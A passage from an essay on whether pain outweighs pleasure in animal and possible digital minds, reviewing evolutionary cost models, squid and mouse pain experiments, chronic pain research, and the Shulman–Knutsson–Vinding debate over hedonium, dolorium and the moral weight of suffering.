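Ng also made the simpler argument, described earlier, that most animals die too young to have had good lives. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a time, and an eastern oyster at least 500,000. Ng added that many surviving males never mate, because in many species a few strong males keep the others away.

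Groff says that correcting the proof does not directly challenge this argument. The argument has other weaknesses. Many of the oyster's eggs presumably die before they can feel anything. An animal can also fail to breed without having a bad life. In the discussion after Groff's talk, Michelle Graham of the Wild Animal Initiative, a research organisation, gave the example of ants, most of which never reproduce.

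Ng uses an invented species to show how a higher birth rate could increase suffering. Each adult has ten young, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth +2 and an early death −1, the ten lives total 6 − 7 = −1. If each adult instead had five young and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. The population grows faster with ten young per adult, so selection could favour the higher birth rate even though it leaves the animals worse off in total.

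The example assumes that success and failure feel the same at both birth rates. That would be reasonable if people suddenly reduced a species' birth rate, which Ng hopes may one day be possible. But Ng's equation implies that, over many generations, the feelings would change with the proportion of young that die.

### Whether common suffering should be milder

Groff draws a more hopeful conclusion from the corrected model, that suffering should become less severe as it becomes more likely. In his talk, he compares a species that loses 50 of every 100 young with one that loses 99. If both have the same average resources per animal, and doubling a feeling's intensity takes four times the resources, each early death in the second species would feel about a tenth as bad as in the first, and each success about ten times as good. Ng noticed this pattern in 1995 and described it as a kind of fairness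 between species.

Lukas Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, calls this the *Evening Out Argument*. In Gloor's version, an animal that can hardly avoid some harm will learn little from suffering intensely, but the suffering will still use resources every time. Selection should therefore make that suffering milder. Gloor thinks that some people in the effective altruism movement have given this argument too much weight. Groff agrees that it deserves little weight, and stresses that suffering may still predominate in nature.

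Groff and Ng support the argument by observing that animals with very many young tend to have short lives. But a short life leaves less time for both pleasure and pain, and does not show that either is mild. *Most animals have bad lives* replies that we can watch how animals die, and that even fish seem to be in intense pain shortly before death. This evidence is more direct, although we can't tell from a fish's struggling how strongly it feels.

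### Resources that a dying animal no longer needs

Tomasik raises a more basic problem in Reducing Suffering's *Fitness considerations for the suffering of short-lived animals*, asking why selection would reduce the total resources used by animals that breed successfully and those that don't. Selection favours animals that breed successfully while using few resources, but it does not directly favour a population in which the unsuccessful animals are efficient too.

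Ng's accounting makes sense for setbacks that animals survive. If an animal goes hungry ten times for every good meal, its hunger uses resources ten times, and it has less left for breeding. But a larva already in a fish's mouth won't breed, so the energy its pain uses can't reduce its number of offspring. The term *n* × *C*ₛ therefore nearly vanishes for fatal failures, leaving only the resources that all the young need to grow a nervous system capable of pain.

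This is probably the most damaging objection, because the model was meant to describe the deaths of the young. Tomasik points out that an animal dies only once and cannot learn from it, so a distinct feeling of dying would bring no direct evolutionary advantage. What a dying animal feels probably depends on how its body reacts to injuries it might survive. The objection does not imply that the deaths of the young are agonising, but if survivable injuries hurt a great deal, dying of one may hurt just as much, however common such deaths are.

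### Mayflies and baby turtles

Gloor thinks the evening-out argument is plausible for adult mayflies. They live for only a day or two and spend that time mating, so they would gain little from protecting an injured leg. Some insects do seem to ignore serious injuries. Injured praying mantises, for example, sometimes keep feeding or mating, though the reports are mostly anecdotal and the insects may be suppressing pain they would otherwise feel.

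A baby sea turtle is even less likely to survive its first weeks, but if it does, it may live for another 50 to 80 years and will need its flippers all that time. Gloor argues that the usefulness of pain to an animal that survives is what matters, not the animal's chance of dying young. Only turtles that survive can breed, so selection favours whatever helped them.

Suppose a turtle hatchling has a 1 in 1,000 chance of living to breed. A wound and a meal then each change its expected number of offspring by a thousandth as much as they would if it were certain to breed. Both effects shrink in the same proportion, so avoiding the wound seems to matter just as much relative to finding the meal. Selection could in principle produce turtles that begin to feel pain only after the most dangerous stage, but it would favour this only if early pain harmed the few hatchlings that survive.

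The argument about mayflies also may not apply to most of a mayfly's life, even if it is right about adults. Gloor concedes in a footnote that mayflies live much longer as nymphs than as adults, and that nymphs spend more of their time avoiding danger and maintaining their bodies.

When animals with short futures do take more risks, we cannot tell whether the cause is weaker fear or stronger pleasure. Tomasik mentions Brazilian fig wasps, which live for one or two days as adults and fight to the death over figs in which to lay eggs. They may fear injury less than longer-lived animals do, or winning a fig may feel extraordinarily good to them. If greater pleasure makes them reckless, each injury could hurt them as much as it would hurt a longer-lived animal, and they would be injured more often.

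### Hunger and vigilance

Much suffering drives an animal's immediate behavior rather than teaching it a lesson from a single event. Hunger, for example, makes an animal look for food and has to return whenever it needs to eat. An animal that got used to being hungry would stop foraging. Gloor therefore argues that we should not expect selection to weaken hunger just because it is common, and applies the same reasoning to the anxiety that keeps prey alert.

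Gloor's point refutes the version of the argument that depends on learning, but it is less effective against the original version, which depends on resources. Hunger has to be strong enough to make an animal look for food, but if a milder hunger would do that just as well and use less energy, selection should favour the milder one. An animal that is hungry all day would save the most energy. Gloor's point does show that common suffering may have to remain quite strong if nothing weaker would work.

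Vigilance is harder to assess because, as Browning and Veit suggest in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, prey may be alert out of caution rather than constant fear. They also doubt that many animals are chronically stressed, since stress suppresses the immune system and interferes with other bodily processes. But laboratory rats and mice that researchers exposed to predators for long periods showed strong signs of anxiety and were slow to get used to the predators. Those animals could not escape, so their reactions may be a poor guide to life in the wild.

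Gloor also suggests that these standing states should be unpleasant more often than pleasant, because there are more ways for a body to be in a bad condition than a good one. But the number of ways a body can go wrong, like the number of negative emotions, does not show how often an animal feels bad, since a healthy animal might correct each problem within minutes.

### Parasites, old age and changed surroundings

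The evening-out argument assumes that selection can adjust each kind of suffering separately. Internal parasites are a good counterexample. A host often cannot remove them, so feeling pain does not help, and a parasite that benefits from keeping its host alive may cause pain for a long time. The host still suffers because it needs pain to deal with other injuries, and a nervous system that turned off pain in each hopeless case would be hard to evolve.

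Old age is another example. Many long-lived animals develop arthritis, and selection does little to prevent suffering that begins after an animal has had most of its young. However, this objection applies to relatively few animals. *Postreproductive lifespans are rare in mammals*, a comparison of 52 species, indicates that most mammals do not live long after they stop breeding. Selection can already be weak before then, because few animals survive to a late breeding age, but this also means that few live long enough to experience this suffering, especially in species that lose most of their young.

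Evolutionary history can also prevent selection from producing the best design. Graham gives the example of the human spine, which no engineer would choose for an animal that walks upright. Feelings may have similar flaws. Gloor adds that separate brain systems may control fear, physical pain and social distress, so that weakening one leaves the others unchanged. An animal with less fear might even suffer more, because it would injure itself more often.

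Even a perfectly adjusted system would be out of date if conditions changed. Gloor cites Michael St Jules's argument that animals' welfare should be expected to fall, on average, when their surroundings change, because they are adapted to a particular range of temperatures, diseases and competitors. Domestic cats, for example, descend from wildcats in warm countries and are often slightly cold in ordinary homes. This is only a weak reason to expect more suffering, since some changes help. Animals that reach an island with plenty of food and no predators may be better off for many generations.

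Parasites and inherited flaws show that a harm can be common and unavoidable without becoming mild. But we can't tell from these examples how much of all suffering is like this, so we can't conclude from them whether suffering outweighs pleasure overall.

### What researchers would have to measure

Nobody has measured how many resources a brain needs to produce a given amount of pleasure or suffering. Groff and Ng are not sure which resource to measure. It might be the energy brain cells use, or the materials for chemical messengers such as dopamine and serotonin. Strong feelings might instead reduce fitness by distracting an animal from other tasks.

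They mention that antidepressants that act on serotonin can cause weight gain and sexual problems, which might mean that a better mood has biological disadvantages. But serotonin has many functions, so the drugs could cause these problems independently of their effect on mood. Ng notes that the human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. That figure covers everything the brain does, so it does not show whether agony uses more energy than contentment.

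To find out whether doubling the intensity of a feeling takes more than four times the resources, researchers would have to measure intensity as well as energy. Saying that one feeling is twice as strong as another requires a scale with a true zero, and no existing test of animal welfare can locate the neutral point. Researchers would also need to measure pleasure and pain separately, because the model assumes that both follow the same curve.

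Graham suggests using such models to generate hypotheses until better data exist. Without measuring resources, researchers could test the hypothesis that young animals react less to minor injuries in species that lose 99% of their young than in similar species that lose half. A clear difference would be some evidence for evening out, though the animals might instead have evolved to show less of what they feel.

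## Why pain can be extreme and lasting while pleasure fades

One explanation for strong pain is that it has to override competing motives. A gazelle with a torn leg may also be hungry or notice a possible mate, and acting on either could tear the leg further. Suppose hunger can reach a strength of 6 on some scale, sexual desire 8 and curiosity 3. Pain would then need a strength above 8 to always make the gazelle rest its leg. Hunger still serves its purpose if pain overrides it for a day, so only pain has to be stronger than every other motive.

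This might explain why the worst experiences are stronger than the best, but it doesn't explain how strong they are, because only the relative strength of the feelings determines which one an animal acts on. Pain also competes with cravings rather than with pleasures, and the rats on amphetamines showed that an animal can want something badly without enjoying it.

The biologists Alonso and Schuck-Paim suggest that intense pain makes an animal give up feeding, mating or defending its territory when ignoring a threat would be catastrophic. Experiments on mice show how pain might do this. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (2021), Phua, Tan and colleagues activated neurons that carry pain signals to a part of the brain that regulates feeding, and the mice ate less often and were less willing to work for food.

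But other needs can override pain. Research led by the neuroscientist Nicholas Betley, described in Penn Today, found that hunger, thirst and fear reduce lasting pain. When one of these is urgent, a signalling molecule called neuropeptide Y quiets brainstem neurons that otherwise keep firing for as long as the pain lasts. Hermit crabs also weigh pain against other things, since they leave a preferred shell only when the electric shocks inside it are bad enough. This flexibility makes sense, because a starving animal that rests an injured leg instead of looking for food will die before the leg heals.

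The priority argument can also easily become true by definition. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories*, a guide for estimating animals' suffering, describes "disabling" pain partly as pain that takes priority over most other behaviour. If we measure intensity that way, pain has to be intense to take priority, but this doesn't show how bad it feels.

### People who cannot feel pain

People who cannot feel pain provide the clearest evidence that people need it. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* combines 181 cases of an inherited disorder that usually prevents people from sweating or feeling pain. Of the patients, 64% had broken bones or deformed joints, 75% had injured themselves, and 24% had recurrent or severe infections. According to *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children*, the injuries of children who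 lack sensation typically follow minor accidents that nobody notices at the time.

Some of the harm has causes other than the lack of pain. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* mentions earlier observations that nearly 20% of affected children died before the age of three, but these children also cannot sweat, so some may have died of overheating. Three quarters of the 181 patients also had an intellectual disability, which may have made it harder for them to learn what to avoid.

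People who lose the ability to feel pain later in life are better evidence on this point. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, describe leprosy patients with so little sensation that cigarettes burned their flesh to the bone, though most had presumably learned that cigarettes burn long before they lost feeling.

Survival has improved among children with an inherited inability to feel pain, as doctors diagnose the disorder earlier and watch the children more closely. Other people can therefore provide some of the protection that pain normally provides, but a wild animal has no one to check it for broken bones.

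These cases show that feeling no pain is dangerous, but not that pain has to be agonising. A better test would compare people who feel pain weakly with people who feel it strongly. Nesse and Schulkin report that genes account for about 40% of the variation in pain sensitivity, and that some genetic variants make a two- to threefold difference. If less sensitive people had no more injuries than anyone else, feeling pain more strongly would have little benefit. Researchers would have to test each kind of pain separately, since someone very sensitive to heat may be fairly insensitive to pressure.

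### An experiment with injured squid

Pain that continues after an injury is harder to explain than the pain of the injury itself, because the damage has already happened. Injury often causes *sensitisation*, a period in which an animal reacts more strongly to signs of danger, or reacts to weaker ones. In *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk* (2014), Crook, Dickson and colleagues tested whether sensitisation helps squid survive.

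They cut the tip off one arm of some squid, an injury that is common in the wild. Others had the same cut under an anaesthetic that wore off but prevented sensitisation from developing. Two more groups were uninjured, one with the anaesthetic and one without. Six hours later, the injured squid swam normally. The researchers then left squid with black sea bass, which eat them, for 30 minutes. The table combines figures from Lee (2014), in *Pain's Benefit to Squid May Hold Clues to Chronic Human Pain*, and oceanbites' *Making the best of a bad situation*:

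| Group | Number of squid | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Uninjured | 20 | about 75% |
| Injured | 20 | about 45% |
| Injured under anaesthetic | 16 | less than 25% |
| Uninjured, given anaesthetic | 16 | not reduced by the anaesthetic |

The fish could apparently tell which squid were injured, and pursued them from further away whether or not the squid had received the anaesthetic. Injured squid that had become sensitised started defending themselves earlier, which seems to have partly offset this disadvantage.

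The groups were small, so a different outcome for a few squid would have changed the comparison considerably. About nine of the 20 sensitised squid survived, compared with at most three of the 16 in which the anaesthetic had blocked sensitisation. The design is still strong, because the anaesthetic did not harm uninjured squid and both injured groups had lost the same part of an arm.

*Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* lists similar reactions in other species. Sensitised caterpillars defend themselves in response to a lighter touch, flies with nerve injuries flee from heat at lower temperatures, and mice in lasting pain avoid the smell of predator urine more strongly. These findings cover the animals' behaviour but not their survival.

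The squid experiment supports sensitisation that lasts for hours or days. In an earlier experiment described in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, injured squid stayed more defensive for at least two days. That is far shorter than the years human back pain can last, and nobody knows whether the squid were in pain or merely easier to startle.

### When pain and pleasure should stop

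In *Post-injury pain and behaviour*, Seymour, Crook and Chen argue that brief pain and lasting pain have different functions. Brief pain makes an animal pull away from a hot surface and avoid it later. After a burn, lasting pain makes the animal rest and guard the wound while it heals. Painkillers restore normal behaviour in injured laboratory rodents, which suggests that pain keeps them resting.

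Pleasure has less reason to last than pain. A gazelle that enjoyed its morning grazing as much at noon as at the first mouthful might not look for water. The pleasure only has to fall below what the next goal offers, so it could fade to mild contentment rather than disappear.

Pain and pleasure could both last for as long as the animal can usefully act on their cause. Pain would then last longer because wounds take weeks to heal and meals take minutes to eat. Suppose a wound feels like −5 for 16 hours a day over three weeks, while two daily meals feel like +5 for 20 minutes each. Multiplying intensity by hours gives −1,680 for the wound and +70 for the meals in those three weeks. One such wound every 504 days would cancel all the pleasure of eating, even though the two feelings are equally intense.

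This rule predicts lasting pleasure wherever an opportunity lasts, as it does for a mother with young to feed. It also predicts that pain should last longer in some animals than in others. Seymour and colleagues argue that long periods of rest benefit animals that can go without food, or whose companions feed and guard them. A solitary animal that needs to eat constantly would gain less from pain that kept it lying down.

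### How pain becomes chronic

Repeated injuries tend to make animals more sensitive to pain. Nesse and Schulkin think this can be useful, because an animal that keeps getting hurt is probably not protecting itself well enough. But a lower pain threshold makes further pain more likely, which may lower the threshold again.

Whether pain runs out of control depends on how many further episodes each episode causes. If the average is half an episode, one injury leads to two episodes in total. If the average is 0.9, the total is ten, and if it is one or more, the total has no limit. A small increase in sensitivity can therefore turn a long recovery into permanent pain. Nesse and Schulkin speculate that selection has produced further mechanisms to prevent this, and that people may develop chronic pain when those mechanisms fail or drugs disrupt them. In *Disease from opposing forces in regulatory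 control*, Frank (2023) argues similarly that the fast, strong triggers of immunity and fear need strong brakes, and that a small disturbance can upset the balance.

Chronic pain might also begin with a mistake about whether an injury has healed. Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour (2025), in *Homeostasis after injury*, model a brain that cannot observe an injury directly and must estimate the probability that it is present. For simplicity, they treat lasting pain as equal to this estimate. The simulated patient can be active, rest, or test the injured part. Testing hurts if the injury is still there.

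For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that their knee is still injured. Bending an injured knee hurts nine times in ten, and bending a healed one hurts one time in ten. After one painless bend, the chance of injury falls to 10%, and after two it falls to about 1%. But if the knee feels the same at rest whether or not it has healed, someone who never bends it will keep thinking the chance is 50% and, in this model, will keep hurting. This is the hot stove effect, as in the waterhole example.

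Recent work on mice suggests that lasting sensitivity has its own circuit in the nervous system. Neuroscience News' *Brain Circuit That “Invents” Chronic Pain Identified* describes a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who traced a loop from the spinal cord to the brain and back. When they silenced it, injured mice stopped flinching from gentle touch but still reacted normally to painful stimuli. Activating it repeatedly in healthy mice made them hypersensitive for weeks, but activating it once did not.

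If acute pain works without this loop, chronic pain is not simply an unavoidable consequence of being able to feel a burn. The loop may have evolved to protect healing tissue, and it may sometimes stay on too long, but the study's senior author, Xiaoke Chen, says it is a mystery why the loop exists.

Modern life probably doesn't fully explain chronic pain either. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* attributes much of the Tsimane's chronic pain to the farming, hunting and foraging they live by. It suggests that chronic back pain was not uncommon before intensive agriculture.

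### Chronic pain and chronic bliss

Some people think chronic pain can persist under natural selection but chronic bliss cannot. An animal in constant bliss would have no reason to do anything and would starve, whereas one in constant pain still has reasons to eat, flee and mate, so it may leave offspring.

There is some indirect support for this. Nesse and Schulkin say that disorders of excessive pain are far more common than disorders of deficient pain because excessive pain does less harm to fitness. About 10% of Americans report severe chronic back pain, whereas the inherited disorder described above affects about one person in 125 million. The comparison isn't fair, though, because most back pain isn't an inherited disorder. Feeling no pain is also not the same as feeling intense pleasure.

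It also doesn't follow that selection tolerates chronic pain just because animals in pain can still breed. If a gene caused chronic pain that reduced its carriers' offspring by 10%, its numbers relative to rival genes would fall to about 0.5% of their original level within 50 generations. Selection would remove it unless it also had some benefit. Bliss is fatal only if nothing can feel better. The creature described earlier, which felt only degrees of pleasure, would keep eating as long as eating increased its pleasure.

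Darwin remarked that long suffering "lessens the power of action," which is another reason to think selection may act against chronic pain. Alonso and Schuck-Paim cite evidence that animals in prolonged bad states grow less and breed differently. Too much misery can stop an animal from looking for food, just as too much happiness can.

Selection has also produced ways to suppress pain. In severe danger, the body releases endorphins, which reduce pain so that an injured animal can still run or fight. According to Seymour and colleagues, many very different kinds of animals suppress pain under stress, so the ability is probably old and important. This relief can last a few minutes, which raises the question of why selection hasn't produced a similar way to suppress chronic pain.

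One possible reason is that an attacking lion is an obvious sign that the body should suppress pain for now, while the body has no equally clear sign that a pain has become useless. Sensitisation also has benefits, as the squid experiment suggests, so selection may preserve it even though it sometimes goes wrong. No one has identified a similar benefit in a tendency to get stuck in bliss. This difference is a reason to expect more chronic pain than chronic bliss, and a better one than the fact that animals in pain can breed.

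Some chronic pain is almost certainly an evolutionary by-product. *Nociceptors as chronic drivers of pain and hyperreflexia after spinal cord injury* points out that spinal cord damage nearly always kills mammals that don't get medical help, so selection cannot have favoured pain that lasts for years afterwards. It proposes that the damage activates a response that evolved for severe injuries elsewhere in the body.

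### Whether extreme pain is useful

The body can suppress pain in emergencies, which counts against the idea that extreme pain exists to save lives. An animal may feel less pain while a predator is biting it than an hour later. If it escapes, pain can help it protect the wound, but steady, moderate pain might do that just as well.

Alonso and Schuck-Paim distinguish two ways a pain scale can develop. It can gain *range*, the distance from no pain to the worst possible pain, or *resolution*, the number of levels an animal can tell apart. An animal ranking ten dangers could use pains from −1 to −10 or from −0.1 to −1. Both scales would lead to the same choices, but the worst pain would be ten times as bad on the first. Selection could therefore have improved animals' decisions by adding finer levels instead of more extreme ones.

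Finer levels only help if the animal can distinguish them. If random activity in its nerves blurred any difference smaller than 0.5, the narrow scale would have room for only two steps, while the wide one could keep all ten. Selection could therefore favor a wider range of pain in animals with many dangers to rank. The same argument applies to pleasure in animals with many opportunities to rank, so it doesn't explain why pain should be stronger.

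Very strong pain can also be counterproductive. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* (2025) argues that pain motivates us to solve a problem while distracting us from solving it, and that almost any system for alerting us to problems will do the same. Someone doubled over with a kidney stone badly wants to end the pain but is too distracted by it to work out how. Alonso and Schuck-Paim likewise expect extreme pain to have biological costs, especially if it lasts, though they acknowledge that existing studies do not measure those costs directly.

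Extreme pain could instead be a by-product of a system that works well for ordinary injuries. If the nervous system added up signals from damaged tissue, a burn covering half the body would produce 50 times the signal of a burn covering 1%. Animals with burns that large would usually have died whatever they felt, so selection would have had little opportunity to limit the pain. This explanation requires pain signals to rise swiftly with potential damage and fade little with repetition, which is how *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes them.

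Pleasure may not reach the same extremes as pain partly because few natural pleasures come from something that can keep increasing without satisfying the need behind it. An injury can keep getting worse until it destroys the whole body, but a meal ends when the stomach is full.

A computer model offers some support for the opposite view, that severe pain reflects what is at stake. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) describes a simulated body that learns how strongly to respond to damage in order to keep itself going. Injuries that take more energy to repair come to hurt more, though "hurt" here refers to a quantity calculated from the state of the simulated body. Without damage receptors, the body still registers an injury, but more weakly, and it loses more tissue. The result shows that a system can learn to scale its response to the energy needed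 to repair an injury. It doesn't show whether the worst human pains fit that scale or far exceed it.

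## Whether the imbalance holds for all possible minds

If the worst human pains exceed the best human pleasures because of how human brains evolved, minds with a different origin might not share the imbalance. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) makes this argument, roughly as follows:

1. The worst human pains may be stronger than the best human pleasures because death costs more offspring than one mating adds.
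2. That difference is a fact about our evolutionary history, and does not limit what other minds could feel.
3. Without some other reason to expect a difference, we should assume that the most pleasure anyone could get from a unit of energy equals the most pain.

Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that a fire can kill in moments while starving takes weeks, so evolution may have made pain more motivating per second than pleasure. Engineers would not have to copy this, and could perhaps build a digital mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst torments. They could also let pleasures last, whereas in humans hunger limits the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance dull most repeated pleasures.

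The third step could be wrong even if the second is right, because what an animal loses by dying may not be the only source of the imbalance. In *Hedonic asymmetries*, Paul Christiano (2020) suggests that an animal that could get great pleasure without doing anything useful would stop doing useful things, so evolution had to remove such sources of pleasure. Christiano thinks this makes very good lives harder to create, but not impossible. Both explanations concern brains that use feelings to guide behaviour, but Shulman's conclusion also covers hardware built purely to have feelings, which would have no offspring to produce or decisions to make.

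### Efficiency is not intensity

Shulman calls the hardware that produces pleasure most efficiently *hedonium* and the hardware that produces pain most efficiently *dolorium*. *H* is the number of "hedons" (units of pleasure) per joule in hedonium, and *D* is the number of "dolors" (units of pain) per joule in dolorium. Shulman expects by default that *H* = *D*.

As Simon Knutsson (2017) points out in a reply to Shulman, these quantities are rates, like miles per hour, and don't measure how intense any feeling is. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that running a mind uses 9 units of energy a second whatever it feels, plus the square of the strength of its feeling:

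| Strength of feeling | Energy used | Feeling per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10,009 | 0.01 |

The most efficient hardware would run many minds with feelings of strength 3. Suppose pleasure and pain both follow this rule, but pleasure can only reach 10 while pain can reach 1,000. *H* and *D* are then equal, even though the worst pain is 100 times as strong as the best pleasure.

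The more efficient experience can even be the less intense one. If a mind in pain used only 4 units of energy to run instead of 9, the most efficient pain would have a strength of 2, and *D* would rise to 0.25. Pain would take less energy to produce than pleasure, but dolorium would feel less intense than hedonium.

So *H* = *D* would not show that the best possible pleasure is as strong as the worst possible pain. Shulman and Bostrom's claim about digital minds, however, is about intensity. They consider the idea that a feeling reaches its maximum when it takes up a mind's whole attention, though they suspect a larger mind could contain more of that feeling. If attention did set the limit, the limit would presumably be the same for pleasure and pain, which would be some reason to expect the strongest possible pleasure and pain to be equally intense.

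Equal efficiency would not make pleasure and pain equally common. Knutsson notes that *H* and *D* leave out the work of designing and building the hardware, so dolorium might be easier to make. The amounts would also depend on how much of each anyone wanted to make.

### What counts as a unit

Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has explained what a hedon or a dolor is. We could not say whether a joule can produce more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride without knowing what counts as one unit of each, and Knutsson thinks the same question about pleasure and pain may be just as unclear.

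One proposal is to measure feelings in units of the smallest difference that someone can notice. But a machine might pass through an enormous number of barely noticeable steps of discomfort, and so score highly on this measure, without feeling what most people mean by extreme pain.

Shulman suggests using evidence such as the choices that agents make and the number of neurons (or their equivalents) involved. For example, if people were barely willing to accept a minute of some pain in return for a minute of some pleasure, we could count the two as equal and compare how many neurons each used. Knutsson wishes Shulman had explained how such data support *H* = *D*. Human choices are also an unreliable basis for a unit, since the price people put on pain changes with the range of rewards on offer. And they could only be evidence about human brains, which are not the most efficient hardware possible.

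In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen partly answers the problem of units by arguing that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Fear and pride are not opposites in this way, so Knutsson's comparison may overstate the problem. But a single scale can extend much further in one direction than the other. For example, nothing can be more than about 293°C colder than a room at 20°C, while the centre of the sun is millions of degrees hotter.

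Knutsson and Vinding also ask why equality should be the default. Not knowing which of two things is larger is no reason to think they are the same size. Someone who has never seen two mountains has no reason to bet on either being taller, but shouldn't expect them to be the same height. Shulman may not need exact equality, though. Having no good reason to favour either side is enough to doubt that pain must be stronger in every possible mind.

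### Comparing the parts of pleasure and pain

Tomasik gives a more detailed case for symmetry in Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, by breaking suffering into its parts and looking for the counterpart of each in happiness. These are some of them:

| Part | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The brain judges the situation to be painful | The brain judges the situation to be pleasant |
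| Learning | Less inclined to repeat the action | More inclined to repeat the action |
| Behaviour | Tries to escape | Tries to continue |
| Planning | Works out how to stop the pain | Works out how to prolong the pleasure |
| Hormones | Stress hormones | Different hormones, with no exact mirror image |

Most of the parts can be reversed. Hormones and other bodily reactions are harder to reverse, but they may not be what makes suffering bad. Tomasik also cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed that pleasure and pain both narrow our attention, teach us what to do in future and push other goals aside.

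Tomasik concludes that some possible mind could probably feel pleasure as intense as the pain of torture. The mind's report of such pleasure would be credible only if it reflected what was happening in the rest of the mind, since anyone can program a computer to print that an experience is worth being tortured for. Tomasik gives moral priority to preventing suffering, so he has no obvious motive to conclude that such pleasure is possible.

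The comparison shows that pleasure and pain do similar jobs, but not that they can be equally strong. A car's accelerator and brake also have opposite effects, and most cars brake much harder than they accelerate. Shulman could reply that people usually build cars this way but could build one that accelerates as hard as it brakes.

The urgency of agony may be harder to reproduce in pleasure. Someone in agony is desperate for it to end, but someone equally desperate for a pleasure to continue might be partly afraid of losing it, which would make the experience less pleasant. If desperation is part of what makes agony so intense, pleasure may have no equivalent. Shriver also uses neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain are not symmetrical opposites. But that evidence comes from evolved brains, so it cannot show that every possible mind would have the same asymmetry.

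### If pleasure is only relief

If pleasure is only relief from cravings, as Vinding suggests in the essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, suffering may have no opposite. The best possible state would be one in which nothing disturbs the mind. Some Epicureans held that the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Hedonium could then be perfectly content, but no amount of energy would make it feel better than that, while dolorium could keep feeling worse.

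Unlike the argument from what an animal loses by dying, this view does not depend on how a mind came about. If it is correct, the imbalance would hold for every mind that can suffer.

Vinding supports the relief view partly with reports from people who have had unusually pleasant experiences. The meditator Roger Thisdell has felt many kinds of intense bliss, through drugs, meditation and love, and still denies that pleasure exists as something positive. But many people would describe their own pleasures differently. Someone who is already comfortable can laugh at an unexpected joke without having needed to hear one. A defender of the view could say that the joke relieved a slight boredom the person had not noticed. That is possible, but if we can always suppose an unnoticed need, it is hard to see what experience could count against the view.

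### From intensity to moral weight

Even if pleasures could be as intense as the worst pains, people could still disagree morally about whether an hour of one makes up for an hour of the other. Shulman proposes classifying utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness and suffering they cause, by how much hedonium they would want in exchange for a given amount of dolorium. Knutsson objects that such trades mix factual and moral disagreements. Suppose Ana thinks a joule can produce twice as much pain as pleasure, and gives a unit of each equal weight. Ben thinks a joule can produce equal amounts, but gives pain twice the weight. Both would want two joules of hedonium for every joule of dolorium, so their shared ratio would hide their disagreements about how much pain a joule can produce relative to pleasure and how much weight pain deserves.

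Shulman also applies his argument to ethics. Some people feel that no amount of happiness could make up for someone burning to death. In an exchange that Tomasik describes in *Is my suffering focus a bias?*, Shulman suggests that such intuitions are skewed because we have so little experience of extreme pleasure, and that a "fully informed self" who had felt both extremes would give less priority to suffering. If he is right, we should give these intuitions less weight now.

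How much more weight we give to suffering than to happiness could decide whether we think a large future population would be good or bad overall. Tomasik guesses that if humanity's descendants settle space, they will produce 10 or perhaps 100 times as much happiness as suffering. At 100 to 1, the future would be good overall if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, but bad if it counts a thousand times as much.

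### Equal intensity and unequal importance

Vinding's main reply is that happiness and suffering would not be equally important even if they were equally intense, because agony is terrible for the person experiencing it, while nobody is worse off if a happy person never comes into existence. Vinding adds that if happiness can outweigh suffering, it could be right to torture some people for the pleasure of others.

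Defenders of symmetry often say that nobody should do this in practice, or that the case is unrealistic. Vinding answers that we face a similar choice whenever we decide whether to work on preventing extreme suffering or creating more happy lives. In *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”*, he imagines a huge future civilisation in which a small minority of trillions suffer extremely and without relief, and asks whether any amount of good could outweigh their suffering.

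A defender could also say that these cases seem wrong because they are unfair, rather than because suffering matters more. Tomasik imagines a button that creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones, and feels sure that nobody should press it. The survey respondents who wanted about 2.6 people in bliss for each one in agony would, on average, agree. But Tomasik suspects that more people would press the button if it created a single mind with one hour of torture and two of bliss, so some of the resistance probably comes from unfairness.

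Unfairness can't explain everything, though. In another of Tomasik's examples, giving Bob a minute's mild headache seems wrong if it lets Alice enjoy an ice cream she doesn't crave, but acceptable if it spares her two minutes of the same kind of headache. Both choices harm Bob for Alice's benefit, so the difference seems to come from whether she gains pleasure or avoids pain.

Such examples matter because they involve mild feelings that most people know well. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom both Vinding and Tomasik cite, gives priority to suffering even when the happiness seems more intense. Inexperience with extreme bliss can't easily explain that judgement. But mild cases support only a modest priority. Tomasik thinks that 15 seconds of pain from a stubbed toe would be worth an extra week of honeymoon for two other people. His strongest reason for focusing on suffering is how awful torture is,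 and Shulman's argument casts the most doubt on that intuition.

### Whose judgement should count

Shulman thinks sufficiently intense pleasures could make a life that also contained great pain "satisfying on balance". Vinding asks who would be satisfied, since someone may accept an hour of torture in return for years of bliss, then decide during the torture that nothing could be worth it.

We could reject any exchange that the person would refuse at their worst moment. Tomasik is drawn to this rule but recognizes that someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to make it last, so we could equally well approve any exchange that the person would accept at their best moment. To choose between the two rules, we must already have decided whether the person's judgement in agony or in bliss should take priority. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that we should weigh experiences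 by how good or bad they are for the person who has them, rather than by our own tastes. His advice is sensible, but it doesn't help much when the person's own judgement changes from one hour to the next.

### Biases in both directions

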